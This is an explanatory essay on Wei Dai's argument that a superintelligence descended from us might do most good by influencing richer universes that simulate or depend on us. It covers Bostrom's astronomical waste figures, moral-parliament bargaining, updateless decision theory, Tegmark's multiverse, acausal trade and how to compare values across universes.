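# Wei Dai's "Beyond Astronomical Waste": influencing simulators and other universes

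## Bostrom's astronomical waste argument and Dai's first response to it

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, published the short essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* in June 2018 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Dai argued that our descendants may be able to do the most good outside the universe we can see. Far larger or richer universes may contain simulations of ours, or events that depend on what we decide, and a superintelligence descended from us might find ways to influence those universes for the better.

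Dai's title refers to *Astronomical Waste*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) set out to estimate how much good goes unrealised while the resources of the reachable universe go unused. The reachable universe is the part of space our descendants could get to. It is limited because space is expanding and more distant galaxies recede faster, so even a ship that left today at nearly the speed of light could only reach galaxies within some billions of light-years.

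Bostrom and Dai both write mainly for total utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. On this view, twice as many equally good lives are twice as good, and there is a reason to bring happy people into existence. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett complained in 1978 that total utilitarians regret both a person who lacks happiness and "the situation where some happiness lacks a person" (quoted in Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, 2025). When outcomes are uncertain, total utilitarians usually rank acts by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one in a hundred chance of saving a thousand lives then counts the same as saving ten for certain.

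### How much goes to waste

Bostrom based his figures on the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which holds roughly 10^13 stars. Earlier work on nanotechnology suggested that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, so computers around all the stars could perform 10^55. Bostrom used estimates that a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer, so the computers could run 10^38 minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, 10^38 potential lives are lost for every century in which nobody builds the computers, or about 10^29 every second.

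This counts simulated people as people. For readers who doubt that a mind could run on a computer, Bostrom gave a second figure. Ten billion biological humans around each star would make 10^23 people, so a second's delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He set aside a much higher estimate, 10^46 lives per century, which the astronomer Milan Ćirković had derived from the rate at which entropy increases, because it assumed that a civilization could use all the lost entropy and Bostrom wanted a lower bound. The supercluster is only a small part of what our descendants might reach, though the larger the region, the more likely it is that another civilization will get to some of it first.

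Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put almost all their effort into making sure colonization happens eventually, and hardly any into making it happen sooner. Suppose the resources stay usable for a billion years, a low figure for the lifespan of galaxies. A delay of ten million years would then lose one percent of the total. An extra percentage point of existential risk would also lose one percent, in expectation. (Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that, if realised, would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.) Since galaxies last for billions of years, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, while the delays anyone could realistically cause or prevent are only years or decades long.

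The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, has an entry called *Astronomical waste* (2023) with a cruder version of the same comparison. The cosmos is about ten billion years old, so we should expect its usable value to decay by at most about one part in ten billion each year. A decade of delay then loses a billionth of everything attainable. A 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe during that decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. According to the entry, many writers now use "astronomical waste" for the loss from never expanding as well as the loss from delay. Dai uses the term in this broad sense.

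One need not be a utilitarian to accept Bostrom's conclusion. Welfare can include friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, provided the theory adds up welfare without counting anyone's for less because many other people exist, and does not discount good things merely because they are in the future. Bostrom thought even these conditions could be relaxed a little. If diversity is part of what is valuable, and it grows more slowly as the population rises, the conclusion survives so long as some other significant part of value still adds up in this way. He also assumed that the future lives would be worth living, which he regarded as a weak assumption about a civilization able to settle a supercluster.

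Bostrom's argument is harder to apply to person-affecting views, which hold that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and that the absence of possible people wrongs nobody. If no one alive today will see the colonized universe, each of us would lose perhaps forty years of life to extinction, which makes it comparable to world poverty or disease. But Bostrom thought it rash to assume less than a one percent chance that some people alive today will survive to benefit. Those people would gain enormously from expansion and have a strong reason to want it soon, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh speed against safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, analyzed this tradeoff for AI. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and launching it at once raises their life expectancy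 unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent. Dai's argument will matter less to readers with person-affecting views than to total utilitarians.

In a footnote to the 2003 paper, Bostrom also set aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people. This possibility is a problem for a utilitarian who refuses to discount anything. If the total value is infinite, adding or removing any finite number of lives leaves it unchanged, so the utilitarian can't rank options by their totals. Dai's later argument comes close to raising the same problem.

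### Tom, Eve and a universe that may be too small

Dai first responded to Bostrom in an October 2014 LessWrong post, where he worried that our universe might not contain enough to be worth a total utilitarian's effort. People had once thought that the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best guess in 2014 was that it would support life and deliberate computation for only a finite time, with room for roughly 10^120 operations in all. By Bostrom's estimate of the brain's computing power, a century of human thought takes about 3 × 10^26 operations, so this would still be enough for more than 10^93 lives.

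Dai compared this with 3^^^3, a number in the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows repeat the stacking, so 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of four 3s already equals a number with more than three trillion digits, whereas 10^120 has 121 digits.

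Dai imagines two people, Tom and Eve, at a time when the evidence gives even odds that the universe can support 10^120 operations or at least 3^^^3. Tom is a total utilitarian who barely discounts the future, and Eve is an egoist who discounts it steeply. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns ($1 million), and that if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Dai made the numbers up for convenience.

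Eve's expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000, or $450,000, and the size of the universe makes no difference to what she can do with the money. Tom loses the same $450,000 in expectation. But he only wants dollars for the good they do, and he would spend them on improving the odds that humanity's future, and above all the arrival of superintelligent machines, goes well. Better odds are worth more when there is more to win. Let S be the good that a dollar does in the small universe and L the good it does in the large one. Tom comes out ahead if

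0.5 × 100,000 × L > 0.5 × 1,000,000 × S,

that is, if L is more than ten times S. If a dollar improves the odds equally in both universes, L exceeds S by the ratio of 3^^^3 to 10^120, and Tom would happily take far worse terms.

Although Tom and Eve agree about cosmology, they gain from the deal because Tom values money much more in one case than in the other. Insurance works in a similar way, since a householder values money more after a fire.

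### The same deal inside one person's head

Unlike Tom and Eve, most people are unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) described a model for acting under this uncertainty, which he had developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each theory is represented in an imaginary parliament by a number of delegates proportional to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and one does what the parliament decides. Bostrom offered this moral parliament as a metaphor that seemed roughly right.

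Dai noticed that the delegates would have the same reason to trade as Tom and Eve. Suppose a parliament is split evenly between a theory on which astronomical waste matters and one on which it does not, before anyone knows the size of the universe. The first theory's delegates would give up all their votes in the small universe for even a few extra votes in the large one, and the second theory's delegates would gladly agree. If evidence then suggests that the universe is small, the delegates who care about waste have no votes left. Someone with such a parliament should now care little about waste in our universe, including the loss of those 10^93 lives, however plausible they find total utilitarianism.

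Dai, however, still seemed to care about astronomical waste even supposing the limit of 10^120 to be certain, and concluded that either no such parliament had been at work when the question was open or its delegates had not been clever enough to strike the deal. Dai then asked whether one should act as if they had struck it. The suggestion comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai had first sketched in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent that follows UDT chooses the policy with the best results across every place where it might be making the same decision, without first using its observations to rule any of them out. Learning that the universe is small would therefore not change its choice of policy. Dai also asked whether the delegates should make deals of this kind from now on, since cosmology and the physics of computation remain uncertain.

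### Objections to the deal

One commenter on the post thought the delegates were making the wrong sort of bargain. A parliament that can make deals could agree on a single goal and follow it from then on, and any sensible goal would respond to facts discovered later. The commenter therefore argued that the delegates should make deals that allocate resources depending on what people find out, rather than redistribute them unconditionally. Dai replied that both sides would still choose to give up this sensitivity to new facts in the case of a short future. Eve's delegates want Tom's to have less power whatever happens, while Tom's care most about open-ended futures and will trade near-term influence for influence there. Dai's argument seems stronger, since the deal is already conditional on how large the universe proves to be, and that discovery is why Tom's delegates lose their votes.

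Another commenter suggested that the result counts against the parliament, which might be a poor model of how people think or of how they ought to. Dai admitted to having become more sceptical of it. But other ways of handling moral uncertainty have the same difficulty. If the theories may not trade, one will sometimes choose an option even though there is another that every theory ranks at least as high, which looks like bad management. If they may trade, the odd conclusion about our universe returns. Dai also suggested, more drastically, that there may be no answer to how one *should* act under moral uncertainty, because an ideal version of yourself would already know the right morality and would tell you to follow it.

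A case that Kaczmarek and his co-authors take from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt shows the drawback of banning trades between moral theories. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is evenly torn between total utilitarianism, which gives much more weight to the choice about money, and common-sense morality, which gives much more weight to the choice about killing. If the two theories bargain over both choices together, each prevails on the choice it gives more weight, so Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction. If they bargain over each choice separately, they settle each with a coin toss. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the theories should bargain over whatever plans the person can decide on at the time. That would avoid the coin tosses, but Dai's puzzle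 would remain, because almost anyone could adopt the plan "If the universe turns out small, I will stop worrying about waste."

When asked for the argument against simply following UDT here, Dai knew of no specific one. But the conclusion is counterintuitive, UDT may be wrong in general, and nobody had yet worked out what its mathematics implies for anything like a human being. A commenter also questioned whether UDT was needed at all, since a philanthropist who splits a budget between near-term and long-term causes will shift money toward the long term on learning that the universe is huge, and away from it on learning that it is small, just by updating on the evidence. That is true, but the result is much milder. Someone who only updates still sees 10^93 possible lives at stake in the small universe and may still give them most of the budget, whereas under the deal those lives get nothing.

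The philosopher Harry Lloyd later gave the most developed answer. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called Dai's worry "entirely well-taken" and proposed changing the rules so that a person honours only the contracts that the theories *would* have made earlier if they had had the evidence available now. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd 2022) applies this to an example in which two equally probable theories divide 100 units of a resource, with a 20 percent chance of another 100 later. On the early evidence, they agree that if the second batch arrives, 75.21 units of it will go to the purchase that the first theory favours. If they had known from the start that it was coming, the figure would have been 55.04. Lloyd holds that 55.04 is the figure to follow, because otherwise the "dead hand" of past evidence governs the decision.

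Lloyd's rule removes the puzzle about the past in the case of Tom and Eve's delegates. If Tom's delegates had known that the universe was small, they would have received nothing for their votes and would not have sold them. Whether this is satisfying depends on what one thinks of UDT. Both theories preferred the deal before the evidence came in, and Lloyd's rule cancels it afterwards because one of them turned out to have lost. Lloyd finds it inappropriate for a theory to profit from evidence that the decision maker did not yet have, but a follower of UDT would say that every fair bet works this way. The rule also does not fully answer Dai's question about the future. Lloyd lets theories sell influence now in exchange for influence in a later contingency, so while cosmology remains unsettled, Tom's delegates could still sell some of today's votes for influence if the universe turns out to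 be vast.

By 2018 Dai had stopped relying on the deal. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* mentions it near the start but allows that a total utilitarian may not accept it. Such a person can instead look for sources of value much greater than a universe like ours full of worthwhile lives. In 2014 Dai had considered the possibility that our own universe was large, which the evidence seemed to rule out. In 2018 Dai supposed that large universes exist whatever the size of ours, and asked whether the inhabitants of a small one could affect them, for instance by escaping from a simulation that someone there is running.

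## How we might affect simulators and other universes

Dai's 2018 argument needs four things to be true:

1. Some universes can support far more computation than ours.
2. Some of these richer universes contain simulations of us, or events that depend on our decisions in another way.
3. Our choices therefore make a difference to what happens there.
4. A superintelligence descended from us could work out which universes these are and how to influence them for the better.

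*Beyond Astronomical Waste* takes the idea of richer universes from the physicist Max Tegmark and treats the other claims as likely if something like Tegmark's view is right. Dai does not try to prove any of these claims.

### A universe for every mathematical structure

In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) assumes that a physical reality exists independently of humans. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it couldn't use words like "particle" or "observation". That leaves only abstract entities and the relations between them, which Tegmark calls a mathematical structure. For example, one structure has two elements, 0 and 1, and a rule for adding them under which 1 + 1 = 0. If we rename the elements "even" and "odd", we get the same structure, in which odd plus odd is even. Tegmark holds that two structures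 are the same if their elements and relations match one for one. He concludes that our universe *is* a mathematical structure, which he calls the mathematical universe hypothesis.

Even if physicists find the equations of our universe, they will still face John Wheeler's question of why it has these equations and not others. Tegmark's answer is that every mathematical structure exists physically, and any structure that contains observers will seem real to them. *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009) places this collection of structures, the ultimate ensemble, at Level IV of a scale of multiverses. The lower levels consist of regions of space too far away to see, regions with different physical constants, and the branches of quantum mechanics. These all share the same fundamental equations, while universes at Level IV can have different ones. A universe whose computers never run out of time or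 memory is a mathematical structure, so on Tegmark's view it exists.

One can accept much of this without accepting the ensemble. According to *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), a philosophical critique, Tegmark's hypothesis leads to Level IV only if one adds that all possible mathematical structures exist. The critique grants that addition, but distinguishes the claim that the physical world is a mathematical structure from the claim that it instantiates one, as a wooden set and a computer program can both instantiate chess. Tegmark replies that anything the world had beyond its structure would have no observable effects. That may be a reason not to believe in the extra ingredient, but we can't observe the other universes either.

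Dai's argument may not depend on Tegmark being right about the Level IV multiverse. *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already proposed Level IV as the default setting for decision theory, because we cannot rule it out and because people might care directly about what happens in mathematical structures, whether or not the structures exist physically.

### Halting oracles

Some of the universes Dai had in mind contain a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program ever stops. No ordinary program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

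A commenter objected that Tegmark's hypothesis does not imply halting oracles, since Tegmark's own extension of it, the computable universe hypothesis, rules them out. It allows only structures whose relations a computer can work out in a finite number of steps. Dai replied that the essay had used "mathematical universe hypothesis" to mean the ultimate ensemble, in which every mathematical structure exists, because Wikipedia treated the two as the same idea. Tegmark's definition seemed to Dai to concern only our own universe. Dai meant that the ultimate ensemble includes universes with halting oracles, though ours need not be one of them.

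This clarifies Dai's claim but leaves open which structures exist. Tegmark guessed that if his extension is correct, the uncomputable structures are an illusion and "fundamentally undefined". He also admitted that virtually all successful theories of physics violate the extension, because they use real numbers, which typically take infinitely many digits to specify.

I doubt the dispute matters much here, and Dai's argument would lose little if Tegmark's restriction held.

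A computable universe can still have the unlimited memory and time that ours seems to lack. Even if only finite structures existed, some would be large enough to hold 3^^^3 lives. We would lose only the influence that depends on an oracle's answers.

### Simulations of us and ways out of them

Tegmark treats a computer simulation as a mathematical structure, so every simulation of us belongs to his ensemble of such structures whether or not anyone runs it. He doubts that running a simulation would make the simulated world more real. A full description of our universe might fit on a memory stick, and he finds it absurd that our universe's reality should depend on whether the stick exists.

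Simulation matters to Dai because, if someone in a richer universe runs our history on a computer, our actions become events in that universe and may have effects there. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Dai's essay explained that the people in a good simulation of us behave as we do, so our behaviour could influence a much bigger world through them.

Dai suggests five ways simulated people might reach the base universe. They might exploit a flaw in the computer running the simulation. This computer could be a natural process that happens to simulate our universe, if the base universe is very large. They might exploit a flaw in the simulators' psychology. The simulators might let them out from altruism or some other moral conviction. The two sides might make a deal through acausal trade, an option that some copies of the essay omit. Finally, the simulators might let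 them out for other reasons, such as wanting someone to talk to or play with.

Exploiting flaws looks hard if the simulators are competent. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, notes that they could edit the memories of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or rerun the simulation from an earlier point. He advises against trying to "hack the simulation". A natural simulation has no simulators to prevent an escape or to help the escapees. Relying on the simulators' goodwill doesn't require outwitting them, but we know almost nothing about what they would want.

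Dai adds two kinds of influence that don't require anyone to simulate us. Suppose the inhabitants of a universe with a halting oracle write a program that would work through our history and stop only if we make a certain decision. The oracle's answer depends on what we decide, even though nobody runs the program. A superintelligence without an oracle might also deduce our decision, much as a chess master can see that a position is lost without playing it out. In both cases, our decision has an effect only if someone acts on the answer.

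### Simulators like us

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, mainly considered simulators who resemble our descendants and simulate their ancestors. He estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. One of the planet-sized computers from his estimate of astronomical waste could do this in about a millionth of a second.

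Let f be the fraction of civilizations like ours that survive to build such computers, g the fraction of those that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

f × g × N / (f × g × N + 1).

If one civilization in a hundred survives, one survivor in a hundred is interested, and each interested survivor runs a million simulations, then f × g × N is 100 and about 99 percent of such people live in simulations. Since N could be far larger, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations survive, almost no survivors run such simulations, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. He gives the third a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number.

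Dai's argument requires only that some simulations of us exist in much richer universes, not that we are probably in a simulation. Dai wrote that Bostrom did not seem to consider such universes. Bostrom's paper does allow that the simulators' physics may not resemble ours, but he does not use this possibility in his argument.

A commenter noticed a problem with combining the two pictures. If civilizations like ours run many simulations, most simulations of us are in worlds like ours, which may themselves be simulations. Many layers could then lie between us and a rich base universe, making its value much harder to reach. Dai replied, using UDT, that some copies of us are directly in rich universes and others are beneath many layers. The same decision governs all of them, so we can choose whatever works best through the direct copies and ignore the others.

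Dai later saw a drawback to this, because the copies beneath many layers of simulation would also use resources on the same project. The eventual superintelligence could reduce this resource use by waiting, since worlds like ours presumably simulate mostly the historically interesting periods and fewer of these copies would remain later.

But the simulation might not last that long. Bostrom suggests that simulators might intervene or end a simulation once its inhabitants use too much computing power. If so, most simulated civilizations would never run Dai's superintelligence. He makes an exception for base universes that allow infinite computation, so the problem is most serious for simulators like us and least serious for those in the richest universes.

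### What a causal decision theorist can accept

Whether our choices make a difference in these universes depends partly on what counts as making a difference. Philosophers disagree about this in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor offers you two boxes that it has already filled. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

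Causal decision theorists consider only what an act causes. They take both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is in them and the two together always contain $1,000 more than the one. Evidential decision theorists consider what you should expect given each choice, and they take one box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, on average, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000.

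Followers of UDT also take one box, but they reason that the predictor worked through the same computation that they are now carrying out, so in choosing its output they choose the prediction too. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) sums this up as "You're all your copies at once." McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule formally. A policy f assigns an action to every possible input, and its expected value is

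EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f. The agent follows the policy with the highest EU.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sets out the case for taking both boxes even when they are transparent, although most people who do so get $1,000 and almost everyone who takes only one gets $1 million. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who developed a theory related to UDT, think we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, so they favour taking only one box.

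Causal decision theorists can accept most of Dai's ways out of a simulation. If we live in one, our thoughts and actions are events in the simulators' computer, so exploiting a flaw or winning the simulators' sympathy would be ordinary cause and effect. They would weight the benefits by the probability that we are in such a simulation. But they have no reason to act to influence what an oracle or a distant mind concludes about us, because our choices don't cause those conclusions. Acausal trade has the same problem, so all three need evidential reasoning or UDT.

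In some cases, only UDT works. In an example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $100, and on tails it gives you $10,000 if it predicts you would have paid on heads. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying only makes you poorer, so an evidential decision theorist refuses. A follower of UDT pays, because the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, on average.

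### Is it all fixed anyway?

Even if what happens in another universe is already fixed, that alone can't stop us from affecting it, or nobody could affect anything. Lukas Gloor, writing for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), makes this point in reply to the objection that our choice only changes our prediction of what happens there. He answers that one could say the same about flipping a light switch. In a lawful universe, he argues, everything that happens was always going to happen, and acting well always means acting in the way that best improves our predictions. A causal decision theorist can still object that flipping the switch causes the light to change, while our choice has no causal effect on the other universe.

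A bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed makes this answer harder to accept. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2 now. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Whatever the past was like, Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2, so a causal decision theorist should apparently take it. Yet everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. One commenter who defends causal decision theory saw no reason to take Bet 1, since taking Bet 2 makes P true. But this assumes that the choice settles a fact about the past, which causal decision theorists refuse to assume in Newcomb's problem.

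### Trade and cooperation without contact

In acausal trade, each party does something for the other on the condition that the other reciprocates. Since they cannot communicate, each has to model the other's decision procedure well enough to tell whether the other will match its cooperation. The parties might do this by proving facts about each other's procedures without running them, which would avoid an endless regress of each simulating the other simulating it.

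Finding a partner may be harder. A critic on LessWrong argued that there are so many possible agents that spending even one femtosecond of one atom's time on any one agent would give that agent far too much weight. Another commenter replied that a trader needs only some suitable partners, and could look for those with simple or easily satisfied preferences. The critic answered that finding one partner isn't enough, because the value of a trade depends on an average over all the agents one might be dealing with. This seems to me the more serious difficulty, and nobody in the exchange resolved it.

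 Dai did not think acausal trade much more likely to work than the other items on the list.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2017 under another name, is a way to cooperate with other agents without modeling any particular one. The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If you play against an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same choice, so you should expect a better result if you cooperate. A large enough universe contains many agents who reason as we do but have different values. If we help other value systems when doing so takes few resources, that is evidence that these agents will do the same and that some of them, not necessarily the ones we help, will help ours.

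Gloor grants that evidential cooperation is arguably a special case of acausal trade, which is also how Dai saw it. But acausal traders need to be able to predict each other, while evidential cooperators need their choices to be correlated with those of agents who want different things.

The correlation needed to justify cooperating depends on which agents it affects. Suppose 1,000 distant agents share your values and 99,000 do not, and your cooperating makes each agent more likely to cooperate, by two percentage points for those who share your values and one point for the rest. You can then expect 20 agents with your values to make the same sacrifice as you, and 990 others to start helping. Counting you, 21 agents with your values give something up, so cooperation is worthwhile if each of the 990 benefits your values by at least 21/990, or about 2 percent, of what you give up. If your influence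 on agents with other values were a hundred times weaker, each would have to provide more than twice the value you give up. Supporters of the idea admit that the true ratio between the two influences is highly contested.

Learning too much can also undermine cooperation. An evidential decision theorist who already knows what the other side will do gets no evidence about it from cooperating, and so has no reason to cooperate. An agent following UDT would still follow the policy that looked best before it learned this.

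### Finding the universes that depend on us

Dai would leave any attempt to influence other universes to a future superintelligence descended from us. It would first determine whether the attempt was advisable and, if so, spend some of our universe's resources searching for richer universes that depend on us and working out what to do about them.

Our universe has too little computing power to simulate a much richer one in full, and no computer here could work out all of a halting oracle's answers. The superintelligence would have to rely on proofs and educated guesses about mathematics. UDT as Dai described it in 2009 assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies these guesses. Dai listed how to handle mathematical uncertainty as an open problem, along with how to translate vague human preferences into preferences about mathematical objects. A superintelligence might solve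 both, but its makers could not check the results by experiment, which is one reason Dai wants AI to be good at philosophy.

### Dai's later view of simulated copies

In 2010 Dai had suggested that we think of ourselves as all of our copies, in simulations and outside them, and decide for all of them at once. Someone who does this might still act mostly for the sake of the copy in the base universe, whose decisions could have the most far-reaching consequences. In a comment about fifteen years later, Dai reported having come to see influence through simulated copies as about equally important, for four reasons:

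- There are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, and so more simulations containing Dai than Dai had thought.
- Simulators may have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors, including acausal trade, curiosity about aliens, research on the superintelligences of the multiverse, the gathering of philosophical ideas, entertainment and altruism.
- Dai has been fortunate in ways that seem more likely for someone in a simulation.
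- Our civilization is doing badly. It looks more likely than in 2010 that we will go through the transition to advanced AI without key decision makers paying attention to important philosophical and strategic ideas, so there is less to gain by trying to influence the base universe.

Treating Dai's good fortune as evidence of being in a simulation fits awkwardly with Dai's earlier argument against assigning probabilities to being one copy rather than another. The point can be restated in updateless decision theory (UDT) as a claim that lives like Dai's are more common in simulations than outside them, but that depends on what simulators like to simulate. The state of our civilization only lowers the value of the alternative and is not evidence about simulations. When a reader asked why Dai believed in the more powerful universes, Dai called it a best guess about something very difficult to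 reason about.

*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* argues that if most of our copies live in simulations that end early, good deeds with quick results happen many times over, while plans for the distant future come to nothing in most places where people make them. Dai instead considers the people running the simulations, and now writes for them as an additional audience, hoping that some will find the ideas useful even if most people here ignore them.

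## How much more the larger universes could be worth

Trying to influence a richer universe would use up resources that could support happy lives here, and the attempt might well fail. Whether to try depends on how much more success would be worth than those lives. With a one percent chance of success, the expected value of trying is ten times the value of those lives if success is worth a thousand times as much as they are, but only a twentieth if it is worth five times as much. In the comments under *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai and a critic disagreed about how many times more success would be worth.

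### Three ways of counting lives

The simplest way to compare universes is to count every life equally, without limit. Suppose a small universe can support 10^120 operations, roughly what ours can, and a large one 10^(10^120). If every life takes the same number of operations, the large universe is worth about 10^(10^120) times as much, since dividing 10^(10^120) by 10^120 barely changes the exponent. Almost any chance of influencing the large universe would then justify using up the small one.

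A second way is to let value rise with the number of lives towards an upper bound. Suppose n happy lives are worth n/(n + K), where K is the number of lives worth half the bound, and our universe has room for 10^93 lives. If K is also 10^93, our universe can reach half the bound, so no other can be worth more than twice as much. If K is 10^96, ours can reach only about a thousandth of the bound, and a richer universe could be worth about a thousand times as much. If K is 10^90, ours can nearly reach the bound, so a richer universe could be worth hardly any more. Dai expected larger universes to be worth at least several orders of magnitude more than ours on some bounded views, though not on those with particularly low bounds. The critic found a utilitarianism with a maximum number of people "kind of wacky" and doubted that it explains much of why anyone cares about astronomical waste.

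The third way uses a measure, a weight for how much events in a universe, or at a place within it, count. One commenter suggested algorithmic probability, which weights a universe by the probability that a general-purpose computer would generate it when running a program whose binary digits were chosen by coin tosses. A particular program of L digits comes up with probability 2^−L, so short programs contribute the most. A universe whose shortest program has 1,000 digits therefore gets about a thousand times the weight of one whose shortest program has 1,010.

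These weights add up to no more than 1, which limits how much the other universes can matter. If ours had a weight of 1/1,000, all the others together would have at most 999 times as much, even if one of them held 3^^^3 lives. The commenter thought that our universe might have a fairly large weight because it has a concise description. But a description of 1,000 binary digits would give it a weight of only about 10^−301, so the others could together have up to about 10^301 times as much. A vast universe can also have short laws.

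If a universe's weight is spread evenly over its places, each place in a universe with twice as many gets half as much weight. Size alone then adds no value, and the universe's value depends on how densely good things can fill it.

### Dai's exchange with the critic

Dai argued that our universe would do badly by this standard. If it supports only 10^120 operations, then under many plausible ways of weighting space and time, more than 99 percent of it will contain nothing of value. A universe full of good lives could then be worth over 100 times as much.

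The critic replied that other weightings do not depend on literal location, and that these will account for most of a sparse universe's value. Suppose one weighting makes our universe worth a thousandth of a full one, while another ignores empty space and makes the two equal. Averaging the two makes ours worth 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1, or about half as much as the full universe, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 2. The critic expected the ratio to shrink towards 1 with a broader range of weightings.

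Dai would give each weighting its own delegates in the moral parliament rather than average the weightings. A large group of delegates would then still think that influencing richer universes could be orders of magnitude more valuable.

Dai proposed a test of how large this group is. It assumes that we can't influence other universes, and that our own is equally likely to support 10^120 or 10^(10^120) operations. A delegate passes if they would be at least 100 times happier to learn that it supports the larger number than the smaller, and would bet accordingly. Such a delegate would give up all control of the future in the small case for a little over one extra percentage point of control in the large one. Dai thought that more than 80 percent of the delegates who care about astronomical waste would pass. The critic put the figure at 50 or 60 percent.

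These answers are fairly close, but Dai and the critic drew different conclusions from them. The critic thought that enough delegates cared about our own universe to stop the others from dominating. If the overall ratio were only five, Dai's methods of influence would be only five times as valuable, which hardly matters when their effects already look tiny. Dai did not understand where the five came from, or why the relevant number wasn't 100.

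### The two-envelopes problem

The critic also suspected Dai of making the mistake behind the two-envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. If yours contains x, the other contains either 2x or x/2, so it seems to be worth 0.5 × 2x + 0.5 × x/2, or 1.25x, on average, and it seems you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat x as a fixed amount, when it is the smaller sum in one case and the larger sum in the other.

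The same thing can happen with moral theories. As an illustration, suppose you give 10 percent credence to a theory on which the small and large universes are equally valuable, and 90 percent to one on which the large universe is worth 1,000 times as much. If the small universe counts as 1 on both theories, the large one is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900.1.

If the large universe counts as 1 on both theories, the small one is worth

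0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009,

and the large one is only about ten times as valuable.

The critic said that someone with 10 percent credence in equal value shouldn't end up with a ratio of 100. The second calculation supports this, because the small universe is always worth at least 0.1, however much the large one is favoured under the other theory, so the ratio can't exceed 10. The critic may have arrived at five in the same way. If 80 percent of delegates greatly prefer the large universe and 20 percent think the two are equal, this method gives a ratio of at most 1/0.2, or 5. But counting the large universe as 1 is a choice, just as counting the small one as 1 is, and the critic gave no argument for it.

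Another commenter wanted a general rule for putting theories on a common scale, and gave the example of "exponential total utilitarianism", which multiplies total welfare by the exponential of the population. Going from 100 to 200 equally happy people doubles ordinary total welfare, but multiplies the exponential version by about 5 × 10^43. Without such a rule, this theory will eventually dominate as the population grows, even if it is very unlikely. The commenter would therefore normalise each theory separately, dividing its values by the value we could expect to achieve if we followed only that theory.

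Dai agreed, and had been assuming something similar. Dai meant the essay to describe how the total utilitarian part of a person should reason, and it did not imply that this part should overrule the rest. Normalising doesn't change that part's preferences. A total utilitarian delegate still values the large universe 10^(10^120) times as much as the small one, but doesn't get more votes because of it.

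In the example above, the answer this rule gives depends on our chances. Suppose we have to choose between keeping the small universe and trying for the large one. If we were sure to get the large one, it would be the best available result on both theories, so it would count as 1 on both, and the ratio would be about 10. If we had a one in a million chance of getting it, keeping the small universe would be the best option on both theories. The small universe would then count as 1, and the ratio would be about 900, which is far too low to justify trying for the large one at those odds.

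### What our universe could buy

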